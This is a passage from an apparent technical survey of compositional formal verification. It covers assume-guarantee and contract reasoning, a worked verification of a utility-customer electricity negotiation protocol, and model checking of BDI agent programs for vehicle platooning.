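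The argument from the first failure is older than this example. Abadi and Lamport credit Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy with the earliest theorem they know of that handles circular dependencies, published in 1981 for safety properties of processes that exchange messages. Cliff Jones developed a method for programs that share memory. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes its two conditions. A rely condition states the interference with shared variables that an operation assumes from its environment, and a guarantee condition states the operation's own obligations towards those variables.

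In 1984, Amir Pnueli first wrote assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic. He had a theorem for circular safety arguments but no circular rule for liveness, because there he joined assumption and guarantee with an ordinary "if ... then". Eugene Stark did the same a year later and required proofs to avoid circles. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport developed a more general theory, but they later said it lacked practical proof rules for some kinds of liveness.

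An ordinary "if ... then" is too weak even for safety properties. In a trace where the outputs c and d both change to 1 at step 5, both conditional guarantees hold even though neither output is always 0. "If d is always 0, then c is always 0" is true because d is not always 0, and the converse is true because c is not always 0.

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, therefore use a stronger connection between an assumption E and a guarantee M, written here as E ⊳ M. It holds on a trace if two things are true:

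- If E holds on the whole trace, so does M.
- For every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states, M holds for the first n + 1 states.

So M must hold for at least one step longer than E. This requirement excludes the trace in which both outputs change at step 5, since each output would have had to stay at 0 for one more step. It also turns the argument from the first failure into an induction. With n = 0, both outputs are 0 in the first state. If both are 0 in the first n states, each guarantee keeps its output at 0 in state n + 1.

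The stronger form allows every program that the weaker form, "if E then M", allows. To satisfy only the weaker form, a component would have to break its guarantee M before its environment breaks the assumption E, and it can't predict whether the environment will do so.

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem extends this to any number of components, each with its own E_i ⊳ M_i, and to a system that is to satisfy E ⊳ M. It uses the *safety part* of a property, which is the strongest safety property that follows from it. The theorem requires the following:

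1. The safety parts of E and of all the components' guarantees imply every component's assumption E_i.
2. The safety parts of the components' guarantees imply the safety part of M for as long as the safety part of E holds, and for one step more.
3. E and the full guarantees imply M.

For the copying processes, the system has no environment, so E is "true". "Always 0" is a safety property, so it is its own safety part, and condition 1 only requires that "c and d are always 0" imply "d is always 0" and "c is always 0". The safety part of "eventually 1" excludes nothing, because any finite run can still be continued to a 1. Condition 1 would then require "d is eventually 1" to follow from "true", which it doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply.

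In practice, then, every assumption has to be a safety property. Guarantees can still include liveness, and they can be conditional, such as "if questions keep arriving, forecasts keep going out". But condition 3 requires the system's liveness to follow from these guarantees by ordinary logic, so two guarantees that each depend on the other's outcome don't prove that either outcome will happen.

A deadline makes "eventually 1" a safety property, but the circular argument still fails. Suppose each output must be 1 by the tenth state, provided the other is. The assumption about d cannot fail during the first nine states, so E ⊳ M requires c to be 1 by the tenth state whatever d does. The copying process doesn't satisfy this. The failure now occurs in the proof about a single process, where a verifier will find it.

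The theorem can also need assumptions that have little to do with any one component. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues that hold N items each and prove that they behave like one queue that holds 2N + 1, since the channel between them can hold one more item. In their model, the large queue never accepts one item and releases another in the same step, but when there are two separate queues, one can accept an item in the same step as the other releases one. The proof therefore has to assume that the outputs of different components never change at the same time. Abadi and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples when they published it.

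### Circular arguments about "eventually"

Some working systems do depend on circular liveness, and McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, gives a rule for them. It proves properties of the form "always p", where p may itself contain "eventually". To prove p at step t, the verifier may assume another property q at steps before t. The verifier may also assume q at step t itself, as long as every circle of dependencies contains at least one delay, a place where the proof uses only earlier steps. For two components, Rushby's version has a delay in both directions:

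```
A:  for every t, if q held at every step before t, then p holds at t
B:  for every t, if p held at every step before t, then q holds at t
----------------------------------------------------------------
A and B together:  always (p and q)
```

The proof is an induction on t, and Rushby checked it with PVS, a program for writing and checking proofs.

Suppose p is "c is eventually 1". At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so the first line requires c to become 1 eventually without any assumption about d. The process that copies d cannot guarantee this, so the rule correctly fails to prove that both outputs become 1.

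The greenhouse controller and the weather service show how the rule can succeed. Suppose that the controller sends its first question unprompted and sends another whenever a forecast arrives. The service eventually answers every question, and messages take one step. Let p be "the controller sends a question now or later", and let q be "the service sends a forecast now or later". The proof that both are always true goes as follows:

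- At step 0, p holds because the controller sends its first question without being asked.
- At a later step t, the proof of p uses q at step t − 1. The service sends a forecast at step t − 1 or later, it arrives at step t or later, and the controller then sends another question.
- At any step t, the proof of q uses p at the same step. The controller sends a question at step t or later, and the service eventually answers it.

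The proof of p uses only the previous step, so the circular dependency includes a one-step delay. The induction depends on the controller's unprompted first question for its base case.

McMillan's example is a processor that uses Tomasulo's algorithm, a method of executing instructions out of order. An instruction may have to wait for the result of an earlier one, which may itself be waiting for a result. The proof that every instruction finishes therefore assumes that its inputs arrive, which can only be proved by assuming that other instructions finish. The instruction that produces a result always enters the processor at least one step before the instruction that needs it, which provides the delay this circular argument requires. The proof also assumes that the circuits controlling access to shared resources grant it fairly.

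The proof covers any number of registers, waiting slots and execution units. Even so, the model checker ran only five tasks, none with more than 20 state variables, and the whole verification took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The tasks are few and small because the method proves each case with only the few units it involves and treats symmetric cases as one.

Rushby describes a similar circle in the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant control systems. Synchronising the clocks depends on a protocol called group membership, which depends on synchronised clocks. But synchronisation in round t depends on membership in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2, and so on back to the start.

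A sound rule may still be incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove every true property. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, show that several circular rules are incomplete and present one that is both sound and complete. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* proves the claim in its title. The two results can both be right only if they allow different kinds of rule. When a proof using a rule like McMillan's fails, the system may be wrong, or the rule may just be unable to prove the property from the chosen assumptions. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, extend assume-guarantee rules to reasoning about what agents have a strategy to achieve.

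### Composing contracts

Car and aircraft manufacturers have a related problem. They have to know in advance that the parts of a vehicle will work together, even though different suppliers build them, often without knowing each other's designs. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed a general model of contracts for such work, in which each part has an assumption A and a guarantee G.

Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, treat A and G as sets of traces, and give the following definitions:

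- An *environment* of the contract is one whose traces all satisfy A.
- An *implementation* is a component whose traces satisfy G whenever they satisfy A.
- A contract (A′, G′) *refines* (A, G) if A′ allows at least the traces that A allows, and G′ allows at most the traces that G allows.

A refined contract thus has the same or a weaker assumption and the same or a stronger guarantee, so a component built to it can replace one built to the original. Before comparing or composing contracts, one *saturates* them by replacing each guarantee G with "G or not A", where A is the contract's assumption. This doesn't change which environments or implementations a contract allows, because the contract requires nothing of a component on traces that violate A.

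Composing two saturated contracts gives:

```
G = G1 ∧ G2
A = (A1 ∧ A2) ∨ ¬(G1 ∧ G2)
```

The composed system satisfies both guarantees. Its assumption is the weakest one under which each component, together with the outside world, satisfies the other's assumption. The part after ∨ adds traces on which at least one component breaks its guarantee. Correct components never produce such traces, so the assumption doesn't need to exclude them.

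Suppose that the greenhouse controller guarantees, with no assumption, that it eventually sends a question (`ask`). The weather service guarantees an eventual forecast (`forecast`) if it receives a question and measurements from its weather stations (`data`). To keep the example small, every question sent also arrives. The contracts and their composition are:

```
Controller:  A1 = true          G1 = ask
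Service:     A2 = ask ∧ data    G2 = forecast ∨ ¬ask ∨ ¬data   (saturated)

G = ask ∧ (forecast ∨ ¬data)
A = (ask ∧ data) ∨ ¬ask ∨ (data ∧ ¬forecast)
  = data ∨ ¬ask
```

The service needs both a question and the measurements. The controller always asks, so ¬ask never happens, and the composed contract doesn't have to assume that a question comes from outside. It only assumes that the measurements arrive.

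A new supplier might offer a service that can work with yesterday's measurements. Its contract assumes only `ask` and guarantees `forecast`, so it refines the old one. The composition becomes A = true and G = ask ∧ forecast, which refines the old composition. Benveniste and colleagues prove in general that if two contracts are compatible and each supplier refines its own, the refined contracts are also compatible and their composition refines the original composition. Suppliers can therefore improve their parts independently.

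*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* formalises saturation and refinement in the proof assistant Coq. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) applies the composition formula to any finite number of contracts, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses a version that doesn't require the contracts to be saturated first.

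A drawback of saturation is that a component may do anything when it receives bad input. *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (Preoteasa, Dragomir and Tripakis, 2018) illustrates the alternative with a component that computes square roots. If its contract is "if x ≥ 0, then y = √x", it can be connected to a component that outputs −1, and y can then be any value. If the contract is "x ≥ 0 and y = √x", the component rejects negative inputs, and the same connection produces an error before anything runs. The method can also derive what the rest of the system must ensure. If x comes from a component that guarantees only x ≥ u + 1 for its own input u, the two are compatible exactly when u ≥ −1.

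The composition formula handles circular contracts safely, but it doesn't resolve them. Suppose that the controller asks only if it eventually receives a forecast, and that the service sends a forecast only if it is eventually asked. Leaving out the measurements, the formula gives:

```
Controller:  A1 = forecast      G1 = ask ∨ ¬forecast
Service:     A2 = ask           G2 = forecast ∨ ¬ask

G = both messages occur, or neither does
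A = ask ∨ forecast
```

The composed system assumes that at least one of the messages occurs. If the outside world can send neither message, it cannot ensure this, so one of the agents needs a contract that requires it to start.

For the processes that copy each other's 0, the same calculation gives the assumption "c is always 0 or d is always 0", although Abadi and Lamport's induction needs no assumption. The formula treats a contract as "if A then G" over whole traces, so it cannot use the order in which guarantees would fail. A designer can put that order into the guarantees by giving each process a contract with no assumption and the guarantee that its output stays 0 for one step longer than the other's. The composition then has no assumption either, and its guarantee implies, by induction, that both outputs are always 0.

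## A utility company negotiating with its customers

A negotiation is harder to verify than object identification, where the two agents share a goal and reach it with a few messages. Negotiating agents have different interests, and nobody knows in advance how many messages they will exchange. Brazier, Cornelissen and colleagues (2004), in *Compositional Verification of a Multi-Agent System for One-to-Many Negotiation*, verify a system in which an electricity company pays its customers to use less power at peak times. They observe that designers hardly ever verify multi-agent systems, partly because the properties that matter concern how several agents behave together over time. They argue that a strict negotiation protocol makes this behaviour regular enough to analyse. They use the DESIRE design method, and their proof works down through the levels as in the object-identification example.

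### The negotiation

A Utility Agent acts for the company, and each customer has a Customer Agent. When the Utility Agent predicts that demand will exceed capacity in a coming period, it starts a negotiation without a request from any customer, and the Customer Agents only respond. The Utility Agent thus takes the initiative towards the customers, although internally it is responding to a prediction.

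The Utility Agent starts by announcing a reward table. The table lists several cut-downs, which are percentages by which a customer could reduce its use, and the payment for each. Every Customer Agent replies with a bid stating the cut-down it is prepared to make for those payments, which may be zero. The Utility Agent then predicts total use, assuming all customers keep to their bids. If the predicted use is still too high, it starts another round with a more generous table. It stops when the predicted use is low enough or when the rewards have almost reached the maximum it is willing to pay.

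These rules adapt the monotonic concession protocol, which was designed for two agents. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the two-agent version, in which both agents make proposals at the same time. In each later round, each agent either makes a proposal that is better for the other agent or repeats its previous one. They reach agreement when one agent's proposal is at least as good for the other agent as that agent's own proposal. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation fails.

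With one utility and many customers, the roles are no longer equal. A customer can repeat its bid for several rounds without ending the negotiation, because the utility keeps raising its offer. Concessions are also harder to define, since a change that pleases one customer could disappoint another. The utility sends every customer the same table and may not lower any reward in it, so a new table is never worse for anyone. In return, no customer may reduce an earlier bid.

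### Three rounds of bidding

The Utility Agent calculates each new reward from the old one:

```
new reward = reward + β × overuse × (1 − reward / maximum) × reward
```

Overuse is the predicted excess as a fraction of capacity, and β is a constant that sets how fast the rewards rise. A larger excess makes them rise faster, and the factor in brackets slows the rise as they approach the maximum.

Take three invented customers, X, Y and Z, who would use 50, 40 and 30 units of electricity in the peak period. Capacity is 100 units, so they would exceed it by 20. Each customer has a lowest acceptable reward for each cut-down and bids the largest cut-down whose reward it accepts:

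| Customer | Normal use | Requires for 10% | Requires for 20% | Requires for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Y | 40 | 4 | 13 | 22 |
| Z | 30 | 7 | 16 | 30 |

Let β be 3 and the maximum reward 40, and let the utility open with rewards of 5, 10 and 15. X and Y each offer 10%, and Z offers nothing. Predicted use is 45 + 36 + 30 = 111 units, so overuse is 0.11. The reward for a 20% cut-down therefore rises to

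10 + 3 × 0.11 × (1 − 10/40) × 10 = 12.48.

The same calculation for the other rewards, and then for the next round, gives:

| Round | Reward for 10% | Reward for 20% | Reward for 30% | Bids of X, Y, Z | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 10%, 10%, 0% | 111 |
| 2 | 6.44 | 12.48 | 18.09 | 20%, 10%, 0% | 106 |
| 3 | 7.42 | 14.02 | 19.88 | 20%, 20%, 10% | 99 |

After the third round the predicted use is below capacity, and the utility stops.

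### Writing the requirements down

The system has three main requirements. Monotonicity means the rewards never fall and the bids never shrink from one round to the next. Termination means the negotiation ends. Rationality means the agents act in their own interests, so a customer offers a cut-down only if the reward is at least what it requires, and the utility never offers more than its maximum.

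A utility that never opened a negotiation would meet all three, so the specification must also require the Utility Agent to be proactive by making a first announcement whenever it predicts a peak.

Choosing such properties is often harder than proving them. In *Specification of Behavioural Requirements within Compositional Multi-Agent System Design*, Herlea, Jonker and colleagues (1999) point out that someone who verifies a finished design has to reverse-engineer the right properties for every level. They recommend writing the properties during design, first in ordinary language and then in symbols.

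The symbols belong to the Temporal Trace Language (TTL), in which a formula can refer directly to traces and points in time. The expression `state(M, t, input(C))` stands for the information at the input of component C at time t in trace M. Each basic fact there is true, false or unknown, and the sign ⊨ means that the state makes a statement true. Consider the requirement that a Customer Agent answers every announcement. In words: in every run, if the announcement for round N is at the customer's input at some time, then at a later time the customer outputs a bid for round N. In symbols, where ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is":

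```
∀M, t, N   state(M, t, input(C)) ⊨ announced(N)
             ⇒  ∃t′ > t, ∃x   state(M, t′, output(C)) ⊨ bid(x, N)
```

Translating a requirement into symbols can add to it or take something away. Herlea and colleagues give the example of a system that tells users about new papers on the Web. At first, the requirement was to keep the user "aware" of relevant new information. Their more precise version requires that a user who has stated an interest, and has not withdrawn it, hear of matching information just after it becomes available. The formal version adds the case where the information is already available when the user states the interest. But it drops "just after" and only requires the user to receive the information at some later time, so a system that delivered each paper a year late would satisfy it.

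### Comparing one run with another

The temporal formulas in the object-identification example each describe a single trace. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) explains that the usual temporal logics are limited in this way and cannot express a comparison between executions. TTL can, because its formulas name their traces. For example, a designer may want to require that better rewards never lead a customer to save less:

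```
∀M1, M2, N, t1, t2, x1, x2
   [ every reward C receives in round N is at least as high in M1 as in M2
     and state(M1, t1, output(C)) ⊨ bid(x1, N)
     and state(M2, t2, output(C)) ⊨ bid(x2, N) ]
   ⇒  x1 ≥ x2
```

X, Y and Z satisfy this because each bids the largest cut-down it finds acceptable, but a customer that maximises its profit may not. Suppose X instead bids the cut-down with the largest profit, meaning the reward the utility offers minus the reward X requires. If the rewards for 10% and 20% are 4.50 and 13, the profits are 0.50 and 1, so X bids 20%. If only the reward for 10% changes, rising to 10, its profit becomes 6 and X bids 10%. X is rational in both cases, yet it saves less electricity under the more generous table. The protocol therefore has to forbid smaller bids separately.

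In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name "hyperproperties" for requirements that relate several executions, as *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) recounts. Hyperproperties can also express what an agent knows. An agent knows a fact in one execution if the fact holds in every execution that the agent cannot distinguish from that one. This definition extends the idea behind the sets of open situations in the object-identification example to whole executions.

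The three proofs that follow don't need this extra power. Each considers one run at a time.

### Why the announcements stop

The first proof shows that the Utility Agent makes only finitely many announcements. It uses three properties of that agent:

- From one announcement to the next, no reward falls.
- With each new announcement, at least one reward rises by at least a fixed amount m.
- No reward ever exceeds the maximum.

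The sum of all the rewards in the table grows by at least m with every new announcement, because no reward falls and at least one rises by m or more. The sum cannot exceed the maximum reward multiplied by the number of cut-downs. In the example, it starts at 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 and cannot exceed 3 × 40 = 120. If m is 1, the utility can raise the rewards at most 90 times, so it makes at most 91 announcements.

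The fixed amount matters because if the reward rose by 1, then by a half, then by a quarter, and so on, it would never rise by more than 2 in total, and the utility could keep raising it forever.

The proof does not depend on the customers, so the announcements stop even if customers refuse every offer. A successful negotiation requires further assumptions, above all that the rewards can go high enough for customers to accept them. The cut-downs in the table must also be large enough. If normal use were 150 units, for example, a 30% cut by everyone would still leave 105.

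### Why every announcement receives an answer

The second proof concerns the requirement that whenever the Utility Agent sends an announcement to a customer, it eventually receives that customer's bid. This is an environmental property of the Utility Agent. Other components must bring it about, but it is stated only in terms of the Utility Agent's own input and output. Agent B needed a condition of the same kind, that its observations produce results.

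The Utility Agent cannot establish this property by itself, so the verifier proves it one level up, from a property of the customers and an assumption about the network. The customer property is the TTL formula given earlier. The network assumption is communication successfulness, which means that every message an agent sends eventually arrives. The proof follows the message there and back:

1. The Utility Agent outputs the announcement for round N.
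2. By communication successfulness, it arrives at the Customer Agent.
3. The Customer Agent eventually outputs a bid for round N.
4. By communication successfulness again, the bid arrives at the Utility Agent.

Messages may take any length of time, which is a weaker and more realistic assumption than the one-step connections between the agents that identify an object. But this leaves the proof with no limit on how long a round takes, and an electricity company has to finish negotiating before demand peaks.

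### Why the customers stop

A Customer Agent doesn't decide when the negotiation is over. It stops because the announcements stop, and the proof combines three properties. The first is the result that the Utility Agent makes finitely many announcements. The second is that a Customer Agent bids only for a round whose announcement it has received, and only once for each round. The third is communication groundedness, which means that no agent receives a message that nobody sent:

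```
∀M, t, N   state(M, t, input(C)) ⊨ announced(N)
             ⇒  ∃t′ < t   state(M, t′, output(U)) ⊨ announced(N)
```

Here U is the Utility Agent. Suppose it announces only rounds 1 to 7. By groundedness, every announcement that reaches a customer belongs to one of those rounds, so the customer makes at most seven bids.

Without groundedness, a faulty network could keep producing announcements for rounds 8, 9, 10 and so on, and a correctly working customer would keep answering them. Numbering the rounds also matters, because groundedness allows the network to deliver a genuine announcement many times, and a customer that bid on every delivery might never stop.

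Communication successfulness is a liveness property, and communication groundedness is a safety property.

These proofs aren't circular, even though bids depend on announcements and later announcements depend on bids. The proof that the announcements stop uses only the Utility Agent's properties, and the proof that an announcement receives an answer assumes the announcement has already been made.

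### Inside the Utility Agent

A negotiation with finitely many announcements may still never end. If one bid never arrived and the utility kept waiting for it, there would be no further announcements or bids, and no outcome. To show that the negotiation ends, the proof needs another property of the Utility Agent: once all the bids for a round have arrived, it eventually either ends the negotiation or announces the next round.

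Given this property, the negotiation must end. The utility opens it and each customer answers every announcement, so every round leads to another round or to the end. Since there are only finitely many rounds, one of them leads to the end. This part of the termination argument depends on the customers answering, but not on their accepting. A time limit for bids would remove the dependence, but it would treat a slow customer as one that offers nothing.

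The verifier proves the new property one level down, by following the bids through the parts of the Utility Agent:

1. The part that handles messages collects the bids for the round and passes them on.
2. The part that predicts the balance between supply and demand eventually outputs the predicted use for those bids.
3. The part that manages the negotiation compares the prediction with capacity. It either ends the negotiation or calculates the next table.
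4. The part that handles messages sends the new table to the customers.

The connections between these parts must also work. At this level, only the environmental property represents the customers, so the verifier can leave out how they arrive at their bids.

### Does the reward formula fit the proof?

The proof that the announcements stop assumes that rewards never fall, never exceed the maximum and rise by a fixed amount. The reward formula determines whether these conditions hold.

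If β × overuse is at most 1 and the old reward is between zero and the maximum, the formula adds at most the difference between the old reward and the maximum, so the new reward is no lower than the old one and no higher than the maximum. In the example, β is 3 and overuse is at most 0.20, so the product is at most 0.6.

With a larger product, both properties can fail. If overuse were 0.50, the product would be 1.5, and a reward of 30 would rise to 41.25, above the maximum of 40. If overuse then stayed the same, the bracket in the formula would be negative, and the next reward would fall to 39.32. A designer can prevent this by choosing a smaller β or by capping the result at the maximum. A reward that starts at zero never rises, because the formula multiplies by the old reward.

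The third premise, progress by a fixed amount, depends on the stopping rule. If the product is below 1, the increases keep shrinking, so the formula alone never brings a reward exactly to the maximum. The utility therefore has to decide when the rewards have "almost" reached it. One simple rule is to stop when no reward would rise by more than 1. Each new announcement then raises at least one reward by more than 1, which satisfies the premise.

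But the increases also become small when overuse is small, so this rule can end the negotiation with rewards far below the maximum. If Z in the example requires 9 instead of 7 for a 10% cut-down, the first two rounds stay the same, but in the third Z offers nothing and predicted use is 102 units. Overuse is then only 0.02, so the next increases would be 0.36, 0.55 and 0.60. The utility stops with the peak unresolved, although its highest reward is 19.88 and it could pay 40. Four more increases would have been enough. The reward for 20% would have reached 16.26, which Z accepts, and the reward for 30% 22.27, which Y accepts. Predicted use would then have been 92 units.

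This stopping rule helps prove that the negotiation ends, but it conflicts with another reasonable requirement, that the utility continue as long as the peak is too high and it can afford to offer more. Assuming that the maximum reward is high enough for every customer doesn't guarantee success if the utility may stop at half that amount.

A rule based on the rewards avoids the early stop. Suppose the utility continues until the reward for 30% reaches 38, which is 95% of the maximum. Termination is then harder to prove, because no increase of 1 is guaranteed. However, three customers with four possible bids each can produce only 64 combinations, and all the resulting totals are whole numbers, so any excess is at least one unit and overuse is at least 0.01. While the reward for 30% is between 15 and 38, it therefore rises by at least 0.057 each round, so there can be at most about 400 more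 rounds. This proves that the negotiation terminates, though it may take too many rounds to be useful.

### Replacing the balance prediction

Suppose that the company replaces the part that predicts the balance with a better one. The proof about the customers doesn't change, and neither do the assumptions about the network or the arguments that connect the agents. The verifier only has to show that the new part has the properties that the rest of the proof uses:

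- Whenever it has received all the bids for a round, it eventually outputs a prediction.
- It outputs a prediction for a round only after it has received the bids for that round.
- The overuse it predicts never makes β × overuse larger than 1.

The first is necessary for the negotiation to continue. The second prevents the utility from announcing a new table while customers are still answering the old one. The third keeps the reward formula within its limits, and is easy to overlook because it looks like a property of the formula. The old part may have met this requirement only because it never predicted a large excess. If nobody wrote the requirement down, a more accurate predictor could make the rewards fall, even though the utility's announcement rule had not changed.

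The three properties don't require the predictions to be accurate. A component that always predicted an excess of 10% would satisfy them, and the announcements would still stop. But the company would pay for savings it didn't need, or fail to avoid a larger peak. The new part could even be a neural network, if someone could prove the three properties for it.

### From the design to the running program

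Brazier and colleagues present their result as logical relationships between levels, which become proofs about the whole system "given that properties of these subcomponents can be verified by more standard methods".

The relationships concern the specification, and a program that runs the negotiation can differ from it in small ways that affect the proof. The system reduces the predicted peak, but the actual peak falls only if the prediction is good and the customers use as little as they promised.

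For example, suppose that the utility continues until the reward for 30% reaches 38, and that its program rounds every reward down to a whole number. Under the changed requirement for Z, if the table offers rewards of 7, 14 and 19, X and Y offer 20% and Z offers nothing, so predicted use is 102 units. The formula adds 0.35, 0.55 and 0.60 to the rewards, but rounding down removes all three increases. The program therefore announces the same table and receives the same bids forever. The design terminates with exact arithmetic, but rounding violates the premise that at least one reward rises by a fixed amount.

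## A vehicle platoon controlled by programmed agents

A proof about the design cannot catch the rounding fault in the electricity negotiation, because the fault is in the program. Checking the program itself would catch it, and for some kinds of agent a computer can do this automatically. One detailed example is *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which checks the program that decides how a vehicle joins and leaves a platoon. A platoon is a line of vehicles on a motorway in which a professional driver controls the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically.

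### Beliefs, goals and plans

Each vehicle's decisions come from a program in Gwendolen, a language for belief-desire-intention agents. Beliefs are stored statements that the agent treats as true, for example that the car is at the speed limit. Desires, or goals, are statements that the agent has to make true. Intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, each with a plan for reaching it. These terms name data structures and don't imply that a vehicle has a mind. The structures are useful in verification because one can check why an agent acts as well as what it does, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011).

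A plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The agent carries out the body if the trigger occurs while the guard holds. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, gives the example of a plan for cleaning rooms. The trigger is a new goal to clean, the guard is the belief that some room is dirty, and the body is two further goals, to go to that room and to vacuum it.

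Two plans for a car with adaptive cruise control, slightly shortened from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, show initiative and response in the same program:

```
+!at_speed_limit : {B can_accelerate}  <-  perf(accelerate), wait
+driver_brakes   : {B driver_brakes}   <-  perf(brake)
```

Here `+!` marks a new goal, `+` a new belief, `B` a belief that the agent holds, and `perf` an action. The program starts with the goal `at_speed_limit`, so the car accelerates without being asked. When the agent comes to believe that the driver is braking, it brakes too. The designer built in the initiative as an initial goal, much as the designer of the object-identification system built the fact `pro-active` into agent A.

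The agent keeps its goal until it believes it has reached it, so the car keeps trying until it believes it is at the speed limit. But its initiative depends on its environment. `can_accelerate` holds only if the car believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, and that belief comes from its sensors. If the sensors never report a safe distance, the car waits forever. A proof that the car eventually accelerates therefore needs an assumption about the sensors.

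### Running the program on every input

Dennis and colleagues built a model checker for such programs, Agent JPF, on top of Java Pathfinder, which checks Java programs. Java Pathfinder runs a program, and wherever the run could continue in several ways, it saves the state, follows one continuation and later returns for the others. The interpreters for the agent languages are themselves Java programs, so Agent JPF can run an agent's actual code this way, and nobody has to write a separate model of the agent.

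The agent also needs inputs, so the verifier lists the beliefs that the sensors could produce and the messages that other agents could send. After each action, a simulated environment gives the agent a random selection of these, and Agent JPF follows every possible selection. With ten independent yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 possible selections after each action.

The formulas can refer to an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions and to its latest action. For the cruise control agent, Agent JPF proved the following, where `A` marks an action:

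```
G (A accelerate → B safe)
```

Whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The check included inputs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, which a faulty sensor could report.

The computation needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives results for a satellite that must take up a position in a formation and can switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster fails. The property proved differs between the rows. If no thruster or only thruster x may fail, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position, under assumptions such as that switching fuel lines repairs x. If all three thrusters may fail, the property is weaker, and the satellite eventually either believes that it is holding its position or believes that a thruster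 is broken.

| Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| x | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The checks were still worth the effort because they led the developers to add plans for cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again after the agent has repaired it.

Checking one agent at a time keeps the numbers down. In another example, a searching robot looks for a person under rubble and a lifting robot removes the rubble. Agent JPF can check each robot separately, and a short proof then combines the results:

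1. If the searcher believes that it has found the person, it eventually sends the lifter a message.
2. If the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free.
3. Every message from the searcher to the lifter eventually arrives.
4. Therefore, if the searcher believes that it has found the person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free.

This proof has the same form as the one about the greenhouse controller and the weather service, except that a program checks the premises about the two agents. The premise about messages is still an assumption.

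### Joining a platoon

A vehicle can join at the end of the platoon or in the middle. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, an earlier version of the same work, give approximate distances. To join in front of a vehicle X:

1. The joining vehicle sends a request to the leader.
2. The leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres and sends its agreement once X has done so.
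3. The human driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.
4. The joining vehicle switches to automatic speed control and closes up on the vehicle ahead.
5. When it is less than 20 metres away, it switches to automatic steering and reports to the leader.
6. The leader tells X to reduce its gap to about 5 metres, and then confirms that the manoeuvre is complete.

The joining vehicle takes the initiative with the leader, and the leader and X respond. In the Gwendolen program, the joining vehicle's steps are plans for the same goal with different guards. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the guards of the later plans no longer hold. The plan for requesting a place applies again, so the agent returns the controls to the driver and sends a new request.

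### Checking the decisions

Kamali and colleagues used Agent JPF to check safety and liveness properties of the joining vehicle. In the notation used so far, with `joining` for the goal of joining, two of them are:

```
Safety:    G (joining ∧ ¬B agreement)  →  G ¬(A change_lane)

Liveness:  G (joining ∧ ¬B changed_lane
              ∧ (request → F B agreement))  →  F (A change_lane)
```

The safety formula means that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes it has the leader's agreement. It applies only to runs in which the agreement never comes. A platoon needs a stronger precedence property, that no lane change starts before the agreement, and Kamali and colleagues also give a formula for this.

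The shorter formula is enough if the modelled leader can always withhold its agreement. A vehicle can't foresee whether the leader will agree, so if it changed lane too early in one run, there would be another run, identical up to that point, in which the agreement never came, and the formula would fail there. If the modelled leader always agreed eventually, a vehicle that changed lane immediately would still satisfy the formula. The greenhouse controller has the same problem when the gardener always gives the order eventually.

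The liveness formula includes the assumption that every request to the leader eventually leads to an agreement. It also forces the vehicle to take the initiative. If a vehicle had the goal of joining but never sent a request, the assumption would hold because there were no requests, and the formula would still require the vehicle to change lane. Since the safety formula forbids changing lane without an agreement, and the leader agrees only when asked, the vehicle can satisfy both formulas only by sending a request.

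Other properties concern the controls. A vehicle switches to automatic speed control only if it believes it has changed lane, and to automatic steering only if it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. It switches off automatic control to leave only if it believes the leader has authorised this.

The agent program has 28 beliefs, 12 goals, and 14 actions and messages, which is too many for Agent JPF to try every combination of inputs, so Kamali and colleagues supplied only the inputs that a real vehicle and leader would plausibly produce. The check then took about 20 minutes, although they also mention 12 hours for some properties, the figure that Kamali and colleagues gave in 2016. Because the inputs were restricted, the results don't cover inputs that nobody anticipated.

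### Checking the timing

Agent JPF cannot handle deadlines and is far too slow to check several vehicles together, so Kamali and colleagues used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, for both tasks. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. It can express, for example, that a lane change takes between 15 and 25 seconds.

UPPAAL can't run Gwendolen programs, so Kamali and colleagues converted the agent into an automaton. Agent JPF generated a graph of 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions as it explored the program. An algorithm then removed everything internal to the agent, keeping only its inputs and outputs. Deleting the 650 states this left empty and merging duplicates reduced the graph to 174 states, and further merging reduced it to 34. From this graph, they built the final 29-state automaton by hand, because UPPAAL represents a step differently from Agent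 JPF.

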